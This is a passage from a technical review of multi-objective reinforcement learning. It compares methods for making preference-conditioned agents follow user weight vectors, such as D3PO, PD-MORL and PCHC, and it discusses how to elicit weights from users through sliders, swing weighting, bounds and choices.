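Ambadkar and colleagues describe this as preserving a learning signal that early weighting discards. In the doorway example, however, that signal opposes an action that the owner's weights favour. A more natural reading is that late weighting restrains updates more strongly for actions on which the objectives disagree, which may make training steadier. The share of the advantages that cancels does not measure the benefit of late weighting, because within the bounds the same cancellation occurs whether weighting comes early or late.

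The third change is a penalty against collapse. For each vector w in the batch, the program creates a neighbour w′ by adding a little noise, and computes

penalty = average of ( KL(w, w′) − α × distance(w, w′) )².

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities under the two vectors, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. With α at 1, moving 0.05 of weight from safety to speed makes both the distance and the target divergence 0.1. If the actions are normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation, the average action has to shift by about 0.45 standard deviations to reach that target.

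The penalty encourages difference in any direction, so the reversed delivery robot could satisfy it as well as the one that follows the vector. It also discourages the robot from behaving the same way across different weights even when it should, as with speed weights from 0.375 to 0.625, where it should always drive Balanced. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the main objective to outweigh the penalty in such cases, which is plausible because they multiply the penalty by only 0.01.

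The tests of D3PO's parts used Humanoid, with speed and low energy use as the objectives. Each version was trained for 1.5 million steps with five random seeds.

| Version | Hypervolume (hundred thousands) | Expected utility (hundreds) | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D3PO | 3.76 | 5.11 | several points |
| Weights before clipping | 1.50 | 2.87 | one point |
| Weights before clipping, each advantage normalised | 2.67 | 4.01 | several points |
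| No penalty | 2.32 | 3.83 | one point |
| Penalty with α = 0 | 2.50 | 3.90 | one point |

When α is 0, the penalty applies to any difference between neighbouring vectors, so it encourages collapse. The penalty's overall strength had little effect on hypervolume, which stayed between 3.72 and 3.76 for multipliers from 0.01 to 1.

Ambadkar and colleagues credit separate clipping with most of the gain over early weighting, and normalisation with a smaller part. Their figures support this on Ant, a four-legged robot, where normalising raised hypervolume by 0.07 and separate clipping raised it by a further 0.31. On Humanoid, however, normalising contributed slightly more than separate clipping (1.17 against 1.09), and it alone restored a front with several points. A designer whose agent has collapsed should therefore check the scale of the advantages before rewriting the loss.

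A front with one point also does not prove collapse. It means that one result was at least as good as every other on every objective, and the agent could have produced varied but inferior results under the remaining vectors. Ruling this out requires the full list of returns.

The main comparison has a similar problem. Several rival methods have a sparsity of 0.00 on Humanoid, which Ambadkar and colleagues take as a sign of total collapse. D3PO's figure in the same units is 0.003, which would also round to 0.00. Their plots are better evidence of collapse, at least for the methods that found only one or two solutions.

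Ambadkar and colleagues did not directly test whether D3PO follows the preference vector. They report hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility. Their expected utility formula scores the agent on each vector using the return it earns when given that vector, so it would at least penalise an agent that reversed users' preferences. On Humanoid, D3PO reached an expected utility of 5.56 after five million steps, against 3.67 for the best rival. Users would probably be better served on average, but a better all-round policy could produce the same gain while ignoring the vector. The researchers also built an interface with a slider for each objective and recorded demonstrations. They could have tested whether the agent follows the vector by moving each slider through its range and measuring how the returns changed.

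D3PO does not remove dead zones either, because it still adds up weighted objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues tried several non-linear combinations within PPO and found none stable. One increased an objective's weight as its return approached a worst acceptable level, so small errors in the critic's predictions caused large swings in the weights.

### Four places to combine the objectives

Huang and colleagues did measure obedience. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ProtoMotions, a software framework for such robots, with five style objectives: energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They compared four places to combine the objectives, training each version with three seeds for 1.2 billion steps:

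- At the reward, the program adds the weighted rewards at every step, and a single critic predicts the total.
- At the advantage, each objective has its own critic, and the program adds the weighted advantages before clipping.
- At the loss, the program clips each objective separately and then adds the weighted results, as in D3PO.
- At the gradient, a method called PCGrad computes a gradient for each objective and removes the part that opposes another objective's gradient. Gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), for example, become (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1).

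They then repeated the first three in a second framework, MimicKit, with a different robot, different motion data and different optimisation settings.

| Framework | Combined at | Hypervolume | Paired utility | Self-response | Rank accuracy | Leakage | Selectivity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Reward | 0.316 | 0.763 | 0.454 | 0.85 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.76 |
| ProtoMotions | Advantage | 0.109 | 0.568 | 0.232 | 0.81 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.41 |
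| ProtoMotions | Loss | 0.103 | 0.572 | 0.225 | 0.79 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.41 |
| ProtoMotions | Gradient | 0.104 | 0.558 | 0.233 | 0.80 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.39 |
| MimicKit | Reward | 0.238 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.92 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| MimicKit | Advantage | 0.298 | 0.776 | 0.485 | 0.94 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| MimicKit | Loss | 0.290 | 0.771 | 0.500 | 0.94 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.86 |

In ProtoMotions, combining the objectives at the reward gave about three times the hypervolume and twice the self-response of methods that combined them later, but more leakage and lower selectivity. Huang and colleagues suggest that combining early gives a wide range of behaviour but reduces precision, because separate critics and advantages keep the objectives apart for longer.

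Agents trained with the later methods also walked much worse, with task scores near 0.4 compared with 0.76. They seem to have learned less overall, and an agent that responds less to the vector will show less leakage.

PCGrad removes the conflicting parts of the gradients, yet it performed almost exactly like combining the objectives at the loss. Conflicting gradients were therefore probably not the main obstacle in ProtoMotions.

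### How an average hides a dead control

Combining at the advantage had the highest selectivity of all, 2.16. The results for each objective tell a different story:

| Objective | Reward: self-response | Reward: leakage | Advantage: self-response | Advantage: leakage | Advantage: rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.295 | 0.441 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.66 |
| Arm swing | 0.703 | 0.152 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.94 |
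| Foot clearance | 0.790 | 0.290 | 0.575 | 0.331 | 0.98 |
| Step width | 0.315 | 0.167 | 0.297 | 0.076 | 0.94 |
| Smoothness | 0.165 | 0.375 | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.53 |

In this most selective version, users cannot steer smoothness. Raising its weight from 0.05 to 0.95 improves the smoothness score by less than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale and affects the other objectives about four times as much. Energy hardly responds to its own weight either. The average self-response looks acceptable because foot clearance accounts for half of it.

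The ratio of self-response to leakage for each objective undermines the claim that combining the objectives at the advantage gives more precise control than combining them at the reward. Combining at the advantage has the higher ratio for arm swing (6.3 against 4.6) and step width (3.9 against 1.9), but the two methods tie on energy, and combining at the reward does better on foot clearance and smoothness. The gain in average selectivity therefore comes from two of the five objectives.

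A user who needs all five controls to work should choose the version combined at the reward, although its energy control, on average, affects each of the other objectives more than it affects energy. Huang and colleagues describe this version as the weakest of the four on energy, but in their own figures it has the highest self-response for energy, at 0.295, while none of the others exceeds 0.048.

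### The ranking changes in MimicKit

In MimicKit, hypervolume was highest when combining at the advantage and lowest when combining at the reward, the reverse of the result in ProtoMotions. All three versions steered well, and their self-responses differed by no more than the usual variation between seeds. The versions that combined later were still modestly more selective. When the humanoid also had to follow changing directions, the later versions again had higher hypervolume (0.20 against 0.18) and selectivity (1.50 against 1.32).

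Changing the framework had more effect than changing where the objectives were combined. Combining them at the advantage gave a self-response of 0.232 in ProtoMotions and 0.485 in MimicKit. A method that performs best in one framework may therefore perform less well in another.

Results were worst in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. With nine objectives, self-response was 0.003 when the objectives were combined at the reward, 0.026 at the advantage and 0.002 at the loss. Huang and colleagues see signs that combining them later can help, but all three agents almost ignored the vector. The simulator's own driving reward kept a fixed weight of 1, while each of the nine preferences had an average weight of one-ninth, so the vector may have had too little influence on the total. Huang and colleagues report the variation between evaluation seeds but not between training runs.

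### Why the two studies disagree

The hypervolume scales differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column make sense. The apparent contradiction between the two studies' hypervolumes therefore doesn't show that their results conflict.

| Where the weights enter | D3PO's test on Humanoid | ProtoMotions | MimicKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | not tested | 0.316 | 0.238 |
| Advantage | 1.50, or 2.67 if normalised | 0.109 | 0.298 |
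| Loss | 3.76 | 0.103 | 0.290 |

Part of the contradiction comes from terminology. Ambadkar and colleagues use "early scalarization" for weighting either rewards or advantages, but their experiment weighted the advantages, so the success of combining rewards in ProtoMotions does not contradict their results. The two groups do disagree about moving the weighting from the advantages to the loss. Ambadkar and colleagues found a large gain from this, while Huang and colleagues found no clear difference in either framework.

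Clipping could account for this. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the two orders differ only when an action's probability has moved beyond the clipping bounds, and they report that clipping affected a substantial fraction of their updates. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the network, was 0.0003, compared with 0.00005 for the policy in MimicKit. Smaller changes would trigger clipping less often, although other settings also affect this. Logging how often clipping occurred while the objectives disagreed would test the explanation.

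The humanoids also trained for 800 times as many steps as D3PO's ablation, 1.2 billion compared with 1.5 million. Late weighting may speed up early learning without changing the final result. D3PO used only four parallel environments, so each update covered few vectors, and anything that restrained large changes could have helped more there. D3PO also kept its diversity penalty while comparing the two orders, whereas Huang and colleagues had none.

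Advantages are sums and differences of rewards and the critics' predictions, so with perfect critics and no rescaling, weighting the rewards gives exactly the same advantage as weighting the advantages. The gap between the two methods in ProtoMotions, a hypervolume of 0.316 against 0.109, must therefore come from critic errors, normalisation or some other detail of the software. Reward scale is one possible cause. In MimicKit, the style rewards ran from 0 to 1 during training, while for ProtoMotions Huang and colleagues describe that scaling only for the evaluation scores.

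The results do not justify a fixed rule about whether to apply the weights to the rewards or to the advantages. A designer can put all rewards on a similar scale, train one agent each way, and run the same axis sweeps on both.

### Rewarding agreement with the vector

Some methods train the agent to produce returns that point in the same direction as the preference vector. *PD-MORL*, published in 2022 and presented at a conference in 2023, is an early example. Its network estimates a vector Q of future returns for each action. To calculate its training targets, it assumes that the next action will be the one with the largest

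cosine(w, Q) × (w · Q),

where earlier methods used w · Q alone. For robots with continuous movements, the method instead adds the angle between the two vectors to the training losses.

The paper illustrates the benefit with an efficiency score from 0 to 1 and a latency score from 1 to 10. The user chooses weights of (0.9, 0.1), strongly favouring efficiency. One action has estimated returns of (0.9, 1) and another has (0.1, 10). Their weighted scores are 0.91 and 1.09, so the inefficient action ranks first. Multiplying these scores by the cosines, 0.75 and 0.12, gives 0.68 and 0.13, which puts the efficient action first. But this is the unit problem again, because latency is scored on a larger scale. Rescaling latency to run from 0 to 1 gives weighted scores of 0.81 and 0.19, so the efficient action ranks first without the cosine.

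If the objectives' scales already match, multiplying by the cosine changes what the weights mean. For whole trips of the delivery robot, the product selects Brisk when the speed weight is between 0.626 and 0.655, although Brisk never has the highest weighted score. An owner who wanted a compromise might be pleased, but one whose weights state how much of one objective they would trade for another would get a trip they value less.

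*PD-MORL* first trains agents on a few key vectors, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), to fit the function that converts preference vectors into directions of results. For the delivery robot, the function would convert (1, 0) into (0.98, 0.20), the direction of Fast.

The conversion depends on the quality of the preliminary agents. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the agent with all the weight on the first objective scored 1,778 on it, while the agent with none scored 3,533. The second objective shows the same reversal, with scores of 3,165 with all the weight and 4,971 with none. The function would therefore initially translate more weight on an objective into a direction away from it, although the method updates the function as better solutions appear. The paper acknowledges that the preliminary solutions represent the Pareto front poorly. Hopper was also the only one of five robot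 tasks on which the method had a lower hypervolume than its best competitor.

Most of the evaluation used hypervolume and sparsity, which would not reveal whether the agent responded to the preference weights in reverse. One small check in Deep Sea Treasure tested whether the agent followed the weights. As the weight on treasure rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the submarine travelled for 1, 8 and 19 steps, which is the right order.

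Yang and colleagues designed PreCo (2025) explicitly to improve controllability. It trains a preference-conditioned policy using a multi-objective optimiser with a regularising term that encourages results in the region of the front indicated by the vector. According to Ambadkar and colleagues, each update computes a gradient for every objective, then solves a small constrained optimisation problem to find a suitable direction. In environments with up to six objectives, Yang and colleagues report significantly better controllability than existing methods, along with more diverse solutions and higher utility.

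Ambadkar and colleagues compared PreCo with D3PO. D3PO had higher hypervolume and expected utility on all five tasks that PreCo finished. On the two-objective Ant, for instance, its expected utility was 3.98, against 2.14 for PreCo. PreCo did not finish a nine-objective building-control problem within the five-day limit. These results do not refute the claim about controllability, because Yang and colleagues measure it by cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the returns. Under equal weights, for example, returns of (1, 1) match the vector as well as returns of (7, 7).

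The two groups also disagree about what the weights should achieve. Yang and colleagues object that linear scalarisation cannot guarantee the desired trade-off. Their objection makes sense if (0.8, 0.2) is a request for four times as much speed as safety in the results. But if the user means the weights as an exchange rate, the policy with the highest weighted score is the desired trade-off by definition.

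Few users are likely to mean their weights as a ratio of returns. Unlike an exchange rate, that ratio depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose the designer adds 10 points to every trip's safety score. The owner's choice is the same as before, and Balanced still has the highest weighted score under equal weights. But Fast now scores (10, 12) and Balanced (7, 17), so Fast has the better cosine, 0.996 against 0.923. An objective with only negative returns, such as an energy penalty, cannot match a positive weight.

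Training the agent to match the direction of the preference vector suits users who want results in a certain proportion, if every objective has a meaningful zero. The designer should then label the control as a proportion and test whether the results match it. If users instead mean the vector as an exchange rate between objectives, a directional term trains the agent to follow a different instruction from the one they gave.

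### Building the vector into the network

A designer can make the vector harder to ignore by changing how it enters the network, instead of changing the reward or the loss. The most radical option is to generate a new network for each vector. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* does this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. It argues that one policy network shared by all preferences may not give each user a personalised solution.

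Keeping a library of separately trained policies also avoids the problem, but it requires training many policies, which is a bigger drawback than storing them. On the two-objective Ant, one such library in the comparison by Ambadkar and colleagues had 3.8 million parameters, against 23,314 for D3PO, but occupied only 14 megabytes.

*PCHC*, a system for humanoid robots, lies between these options. It feeds the vector to the policy in the usual way but also uses it to blend the outputs of five expert networks at fixed positions, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, along the range between two objectives. In most networks of this type, a trained gating network chooses the blend. Here a fixed formula, the Beta distribution, sets the share of the expert at position x in proportion to

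x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1), with a = a₀ + s × w₁ and b = b₀ + s × w₂.

For example, if a₀ and b₀ are 1 and s is 4, the vector (0.75, 0.25) gives the three middle experts shares of 7, 35 and 59 per cent, and (0.25, 0.75) reverses the order. The policy can therefore collapse only if the experts learn nearly the same behaviour. Moving the end positions slightly inwards avoids the zero or infinite values that the formula gives at exactly 0 and 1 for most settings.

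The researchers tested the system on two tasks in which resistance to pushes conflicts with another goal: low energy use when getting up after a fall, and long strides when walking. The energy figures cover both getting up and standing.

| Weight on resisting pushes | Energy when getting up (joules) | Trials without a fall after a strong push | Stride (metres) | Deviation from path (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
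| 0 | 463 | 62% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 481 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 518 | 76% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 583 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 666 | 97% | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Every column changes in the right direction at every step, and each shows a physical quantity that a user would recognise. Under equal weights, the robot also used less energy and fell less often than a conventional policy with fixed rewards, which used 550 joules and stayed up in 69 per cent of trials. *PCHC* normalises the objectives and then combines them at the advantage, so combining them at that stage does not necessarily prevent good steering. However, it used only two objectives, while the humanoids in ProtoMotions had five.

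It is less clear how much of this success is due to the Beta formula. Replacing the formula with a trained gating network lowered hypervolume from 313.8 to 306.0 for getting up and from 0.20 to 0.14 for walking. The researchers did not report how well the gating-network version followed the vector, so the formula may have widened the range of behaviour without making the agent follow the vector more closely. The formula also currently handles only two objectives.

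They also checked whether training one policy to serve every preference made it worse at each one. For both tasks, they trained separate policies, each with one fixed vector, and plotted their results beside those of the shared policy at the same vectors. They describe the performance as comparable but give no figures for the gaps or for the variation between training runs. A designer who repeats this check should report the difference in weighted score at each vector, because the shared policy could serve one preference badly even if the average loss is small.

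## Asking people for their preferences directly

An agent can follow its preference vector perfectly and still disappoint the user, because the user may have entered weights that don't match what they want. Designers who ask users directly usually have them enter weights with sliders or boxes, choose from a menu of outcomes the agent has achieved, or set limits on individual objectives. People find some of these methods much easier to use accurately than others.

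### Matching the interface to the situation

Roijers and colleagues distinguish three scenarios by when the weights become known. In the unknown weights scenario, the weights are unknown during training but known by the time the agent has to act. The transport operator who looks up the day's price for pollution credits is an example, and needs only a box for typing in the weights.

In the decision support scenario, nobody can state the weights even after training, so the user should choose from a set of outcomes. Roijers and colleagues point out that decision analysts normally show people the alternatives before asking about their preferences. In the known weights scenario, the designer has the weights before training, so one policy is enough and the user needs no control.

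A designer can add limits in any of these scenarios. Roijers and colleagues treat a limit as a strict priority over the other objectives, so an interface should ask for a limit only if the user would accept that priority.

The delivery robot's owner has no fixed rate for trading speed against safety, so a menu of outcomes suits this owner better than a slider for weights. With a preference-conditioned network, the designer can build the kind of menu Reymond and colleagues describe by storing each non-dominated test result with the vector that produced it. When the owner picks the result (7, 7), the program sends its stored vector to the network, so the menu works even if the network maps preference vectors to the wrong policies.

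But menus can become very long. Alegre and colleagues ran their humanoid under 8,192 random weight vectors with seven objectives, and none of the results dominated another. Song, Gebhardt and colleagues (2025) study automatic screen layouts in *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation*, and they object that trying out every Pareto-optimal design takes too much of the user's time.

Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, narrows the user's options during training. In each round the user picks a favourite from the results so far, and the algorithm then searches only for policies that improve on it. The tests used an artificial utility function instead of a real user. The method tended to converge faster than ordinary training when that function strongly favoured one objective, but it could get stuck in a local optimum.

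### Why importance is not a weight

If the robot's owner says that safety is twice as important as speed, we still don't know how many points of speed a point of safety is worth, so weights of (0.33, 0.67) may not match the owner's preference. On normalised scores, where one unit is an objective's whole range, the right weight also depends on how wide that range is.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. Normalising stretches the $200 price difference over the full 0–10 scale, so the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive one, which is best on everything else, scores 3.0. If the buyer adjusts the weights for the ranges, the weight on price falls to 0.18 and the most expensive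 car wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

Decision analysts call this adjustment the range sensitivity principle. If the range of one objective halves, its weight should halve relative to the others. A range sensitivity index measures how closely people follow the principle, from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for the full adjustment.

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two ways of eliciting weights and found that people adjusted their weights too little to the attribute ranges with both. According to Monat's review, the study's index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler found the same mean. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct ratings of importance,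 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 for judgements about explicit trade-offs. However, Monat also lists a 1990 study by Goldstein that found relatively high sensitivity.

People may have a sensible reason for not adjusting their weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to change their answer when the analyst adds or removes a few options. Their answer may fairly reflect their general values, but it is still the wrong weight for a normalised score.

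### Swing weighting the robot

In swing weighting, people rate specific improvements instead of importance. Suppose the robot's scores for speed and safety both range from 2 to 10. An interviewer asks the owner to imagine a robot that scores 2 on both, and to choose which score to raise to 10 first. If the owner chooses speed, that improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The owner then rates the safety swing relative to it, say at 80 points. Dividing each rating by the total gives weights of 100/180 = 0.56 for speed and 0.44 for safety, and the robot drives Balanced.

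Now suppose a delivery deadline rules out Careful, and the designer normalises again over the three remaining policies. Speed now runs from 7 to 10 and safety from 2 to 7, so the swings are 3 and 5 points instead of 8 and 8. An owner whose exchange rate has not changed should rate them in the ratio

speed : safety = 100 × 3 : 80 × 5 = 75 : 100,

which gives normalised weights of 0.43 and 0.57. An owner who is thinking of importance will probably leave the slider at 0.56.

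| Speed weight after Careful is gone | Fast | Brisk | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56, no adjustment | **0.56** | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 0.51, a third of the adjustment | **0.51** | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.43, full adjustment | 0.43 | 0.44 | **0.57** |

Without the adjustment, the robot switches to Fast and its safety falls from 7 to 2, although the owner's wishes haven't changed and Balanced is still available. If the agent was trained on the original scores, the program has to divide each swing weight by its range and rescale the results to sum to one. For the last row, this gives 0.56 and 0.44 again.

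Monat doubts that swing weighting is good enough. In the car example, the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9 when the weights are adjusted to an index of 0.62, the level Fischer measured for swing weights. Monat instead proposes a global scale, where the buyer names the prices that would deserve a 0 and a 10 based on experience rather than on the cars for sale. The buyer then gives ordinary importance weights.

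One advantage of this for a trained agent is that the scale stays the same when policies are added or removed. But it works only if the user understands the scale. Most people know what an expensive car is, but few could name the best and worst possible values of a smoothness reward. For such objectives, asking about a trade-off between real outcomes is probably safer, such as how much safety the owner would give up, starting from Balanced, for one more point of speed.

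### What happened when people set the controls

*Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, 2024) tested four interfaces for a film recommender with three objectives: relevance to the user's taste, diversity and novelty. The final sample was 121 people recruited online, with at least 30 for each interface. In each of six rounds, participants saw ten films chosen for relevance alone beside ten chosen using their current weights for the three objectives. They marked the films they would consider watching that night, rated both lists and then adjusted the weights.

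One group had ordinary sliders. A second group had the same sliders, but the program secretly raised the weight on relevance by half. For each objective, the third group chose an option from "less" to "more" relative to the previous round. The fourth group distributed virtual coins and received four new ones each round.

| Interface | Relevance weight | Diversity weight | Novelty weight | Films selected | Mean rating (of 5) |
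|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 31.6% | 2.74 |
| Sliders with hidden boost | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 31.2% | 2.95 |
| Less or more | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 30.7% | 2.85 |
| Coins | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 24.7% | 2.57 |

People who used coins put less weight on relevance and liked the results least. Their initial preferences were similar to everyone else's, so the interface seems to have changed the weights they gave. They also found it easier to set the right weights than the slider groups did, so an interface that feels easy may still produce poor weights. The options from "less" to "more" did about as well as sliders on selections, and participants found the purpose of the adjustments clearer.

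Declared preferences were a poor guide to what people accepted. In an earlier study, the same researchers had found that users chose less novel and less diverse films than they said they wanted. The 2024 results were similar. From the lists built with their own weights, participants picked films that were more relevant and less diverse than the lists as a whole. They also selected more films from the lists built without their weights (3,096 against 2,200) and rated those lists higher (3.36 against 2.78). However, asking what someone would watch tonight may favour safe choices, and the benefits of diversity might take longer than six rounds to appear.

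In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2021) asked 100 online workers how much a robot crossing a grid should prioritize short distance, low risk and collecting many packages. Each person answered in four ways: typing percentages that summed to 100, rating each objective on a scale, comparing the objectives in pairs by name, and comparing routes that were each best for one objective. The four methods can give different weights for the same person, so the researchers combined the results into an interval for each weight.

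They then showed participants two plans for each of three maps, one that fitted these intervals and one that did not. People preferred the fitting plan in 63 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. The effect is real but modest, given that the rival plan was arbitrary. The study also can't show which of the four methods worked best, because every plan used all of them.

The intervals are still a good idea for an interface. If the delivery robot's owner is sure only that the speed weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the program doesn't need to ask anything else, because Balanced is the best policy throughout that range. If the owner's range is 0.55 to 0.7, either Balanced or Fast could be best, so the program should show the owner both.

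The best evidence on limits comes from *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025). A hard bound is a limit that the result must not break, and a soft bound is a target the user hopes to reach. For example, when planning radiotherapy from inside the body, a doctor may aim to cover 95 per cent of a tumour but refuse any plan that covers less than 90 per cent. After seeing a few plans, the doctor moves one bound, and the program proposes new plans near the new bound.

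In one study, 21 online workers chose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour to fit a brief. They expressed their preferences by setting bounds with sliders, comparing images in pairs, or ranking all or some of the images. By the second round, bounds had led to significantly better images than pairwise comparison or full ranking. Workers rated bounds 4.25 out of 5 for expressing what they wanted, against 3.20 for pairwise comparison, but also rated them more tiring, at 3.75 against 2.75. The quality score was calculated from soft and hard bounds, which may have favoured the bounds method.

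In a second test, one expert had 30 minutes to plan treatment for three past patients, with six objectives. On a scale where the clinically approved plans score 1, the expert averaged 1.11 with bounds and 0.80 with pairwise comparison. In one case, the plan found with bounds covered slightly more of the tumour than the approved plan (96.0 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent) and gave the bladder a lower dose. A single expert is little evidence. Doctors also already think in dose limits, so bounds should work best for users like them.

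The recommender and the two planning tools in these three studies calculated a new result for each request. None used a preference-conditioned policy, so there was no network that might respond incorrectly to participants' answers.

### Experts who tune by watching

Alegre and colleagues, working as expert users, steered a trained policy on a two-legged robot. They wanted the robot to perform a double pirouette, which a state-of-the-art controller with fixed weights could not do. They adjusted the reward weights one at a time while the robot was operating and watched the effect. They found that no single weight vector was enough, because the robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up its spin and a high weight on smoothness at the end to come out of it cleanly.

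The tuning took about a day. Training had taken about five days, so retraining after every attempt would have been impractical, even though a policy for one fixed set of weights trains somewhat faster. For a dance, they raised the weight on smoothness to reduce how much the joints shook, and the improvement is audible in the motors.

This approach avoids most of the problem with importance, because an engineer who turns up smoothness until the shaking stops is responding to an outcome and doesn't need to know what a weight of 0.3 means. But it takes patience, and bad settings must not damage the robot. Alegre and colleagues also trained a second network to choose the weights from moment to moment, rewarding it for movement that looked like the recordings. In simulation, the average joint error was 9.55 degrees with this network, compared with 10.02 degrees with equal weights. They suggest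 that an artist could edit the network's choices by hand, but they did not test this with artists or any other outside users.

Even experts struggle to set reward weights without immediate feedback from the agent. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The weights had to match the judgement of another expert, who had marked the better video clip in each of 15 pairs. All participants saw the total reward their weights gave to every clip, and six also saw an agreement score. This score is the number of pairs on which the weights agree with the expert minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. Weights that agree on 12 pairs and disagree on 3 would score 0.6.

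The researchers then trained agents on the final weights. Agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if their designer had seen the score, and in 20 per cent if not. The groups had only six and five participants, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Participants with the score needed only slightly fewer adjustments on average, 44 compared with 50. In an earlier test, reported in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners only had to choose the better of two finished reward functions. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time unaided and 93 per cent of the time with the score.

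Very few studies have had independent users set the preference vector of a trained multi-objective agent and then judge its behaviour. Several recent studies come close. In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 people used sliders to define a task for a simulated human body. They generally found the sliders intuitive, but the program trained a new policy for each task. Most of their suggestions were about the reward weights, for instance to reduce jitter. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) had participants judge preference vectors that a program had made from their own words, but the robot did not run those vectors during the user study. The human feedback in *LEMUR* (2026) came from its authors. It is therefore unknown how often an ordinary user with a slider and a well-trained agent gets the behaviour they wanted.

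### What the user should see

Until such studies exist, the safest interface shows users the likely result of a choice before they commit to it. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes such a tool for policymakers who must weigh infections against economic damage. The tool computes a policy for each of several representative weights, simulates many possible futures under each policy and displays the range of likely outcomes. The delivery robot's slider could likewise show the average and spread of trip times and of near misses per hundred trips.

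Policies with similar scores can differ in ways that matter to the user. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, built a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which policies with neighbouring scores send the submarine to opposite sides of the map. If one side were foreign waters, the choice would matter a great deal, but none of the objectives measures which side the submarine goes to. Their program compares recorded runs and flags pairs of policies whose behaviour differs far more than their scores. A person still has to decide whether the difference is important, so a menu of policies should include a short clip of each flagged one.

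The slider should also mark its dead zones. On the robot's slider, it would be enough to draw a line at each of the two switching points and label each stretch with the policy's name. Dead zones can be very wide. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports perfect accuracy in a simulated reaction task for every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 without an effort penalty, although the researchers trained a new agent for each weight.

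If a user asks for something the agent can't do, the interface should refuse and offer the nearest alternatives. An owner who demands at least 8 for speed and 5 for safety should learn that Brisk misses the safety limit by one point and Balanced misses the speed limit by one. Showing how a limit on one objective affects the others also helps. With a safety limit of 7.5, the robot has to use Careful, which has a speed of 2, but lowering the limit to 7 raises the speed to 7. Chen, Truong and colleagues gave their tool a similar check for better results just outside the user's bounds. With this check, users wasted fewer rounds after a good result had appeared.

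These displays also have to fit the current task. Alegre and colleagues found that standing, walking and dancing each have a different Pareto front, so a forecast based on measurements of the robot walking may be wrong when it dances. The program should store separate forecasts for each task and leave the display blank where it has none.

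## Inferring the vector from choices, demonstrations or words

People who can't put a number on safety can often say which of two trips they liked better. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) argues that such comparisons are easier to give than scores and usually more consistent over time, because a score may shift with a person's mood or the weather. A program can infer weights from these choices, from a demonstration or from an instruction in ordinary words, but it has to assume something about how the user's behaviour relates to their wishes.

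### How a choice limits the weights

Suppose the delivery robot's owner prefers outcome a to outcome b. If weights describe what the owner wants, a must have the higher weighted score:

w · (a − b) > 0.

If the owner prefers Balanced (7, 7) to Fast (10, 2), the difference between the two is (−3, 5). With a speed weight of w, the preference means −3w + 5(1 − w) > 0, so w is below 0.625. If the owner also prefers Balanced to Careful (2, 10), w must be above 0.375. Balanced is the best policy for every w between those two values, so the program can stop without narrowing the range further.

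The order of the questions also matters. A good question separates policies, even if it divides the weights unevenly. Asking about Fast and Careful first splits the slider in half, at 0.5, but Balanced remains possible on both sides, so the owner always has to answer a second question. If the program starts with Balanced and Fast, an owner who picks Fast is finished after one question. With all weights equally likely, this order averages 1.6 questions instead of 2.

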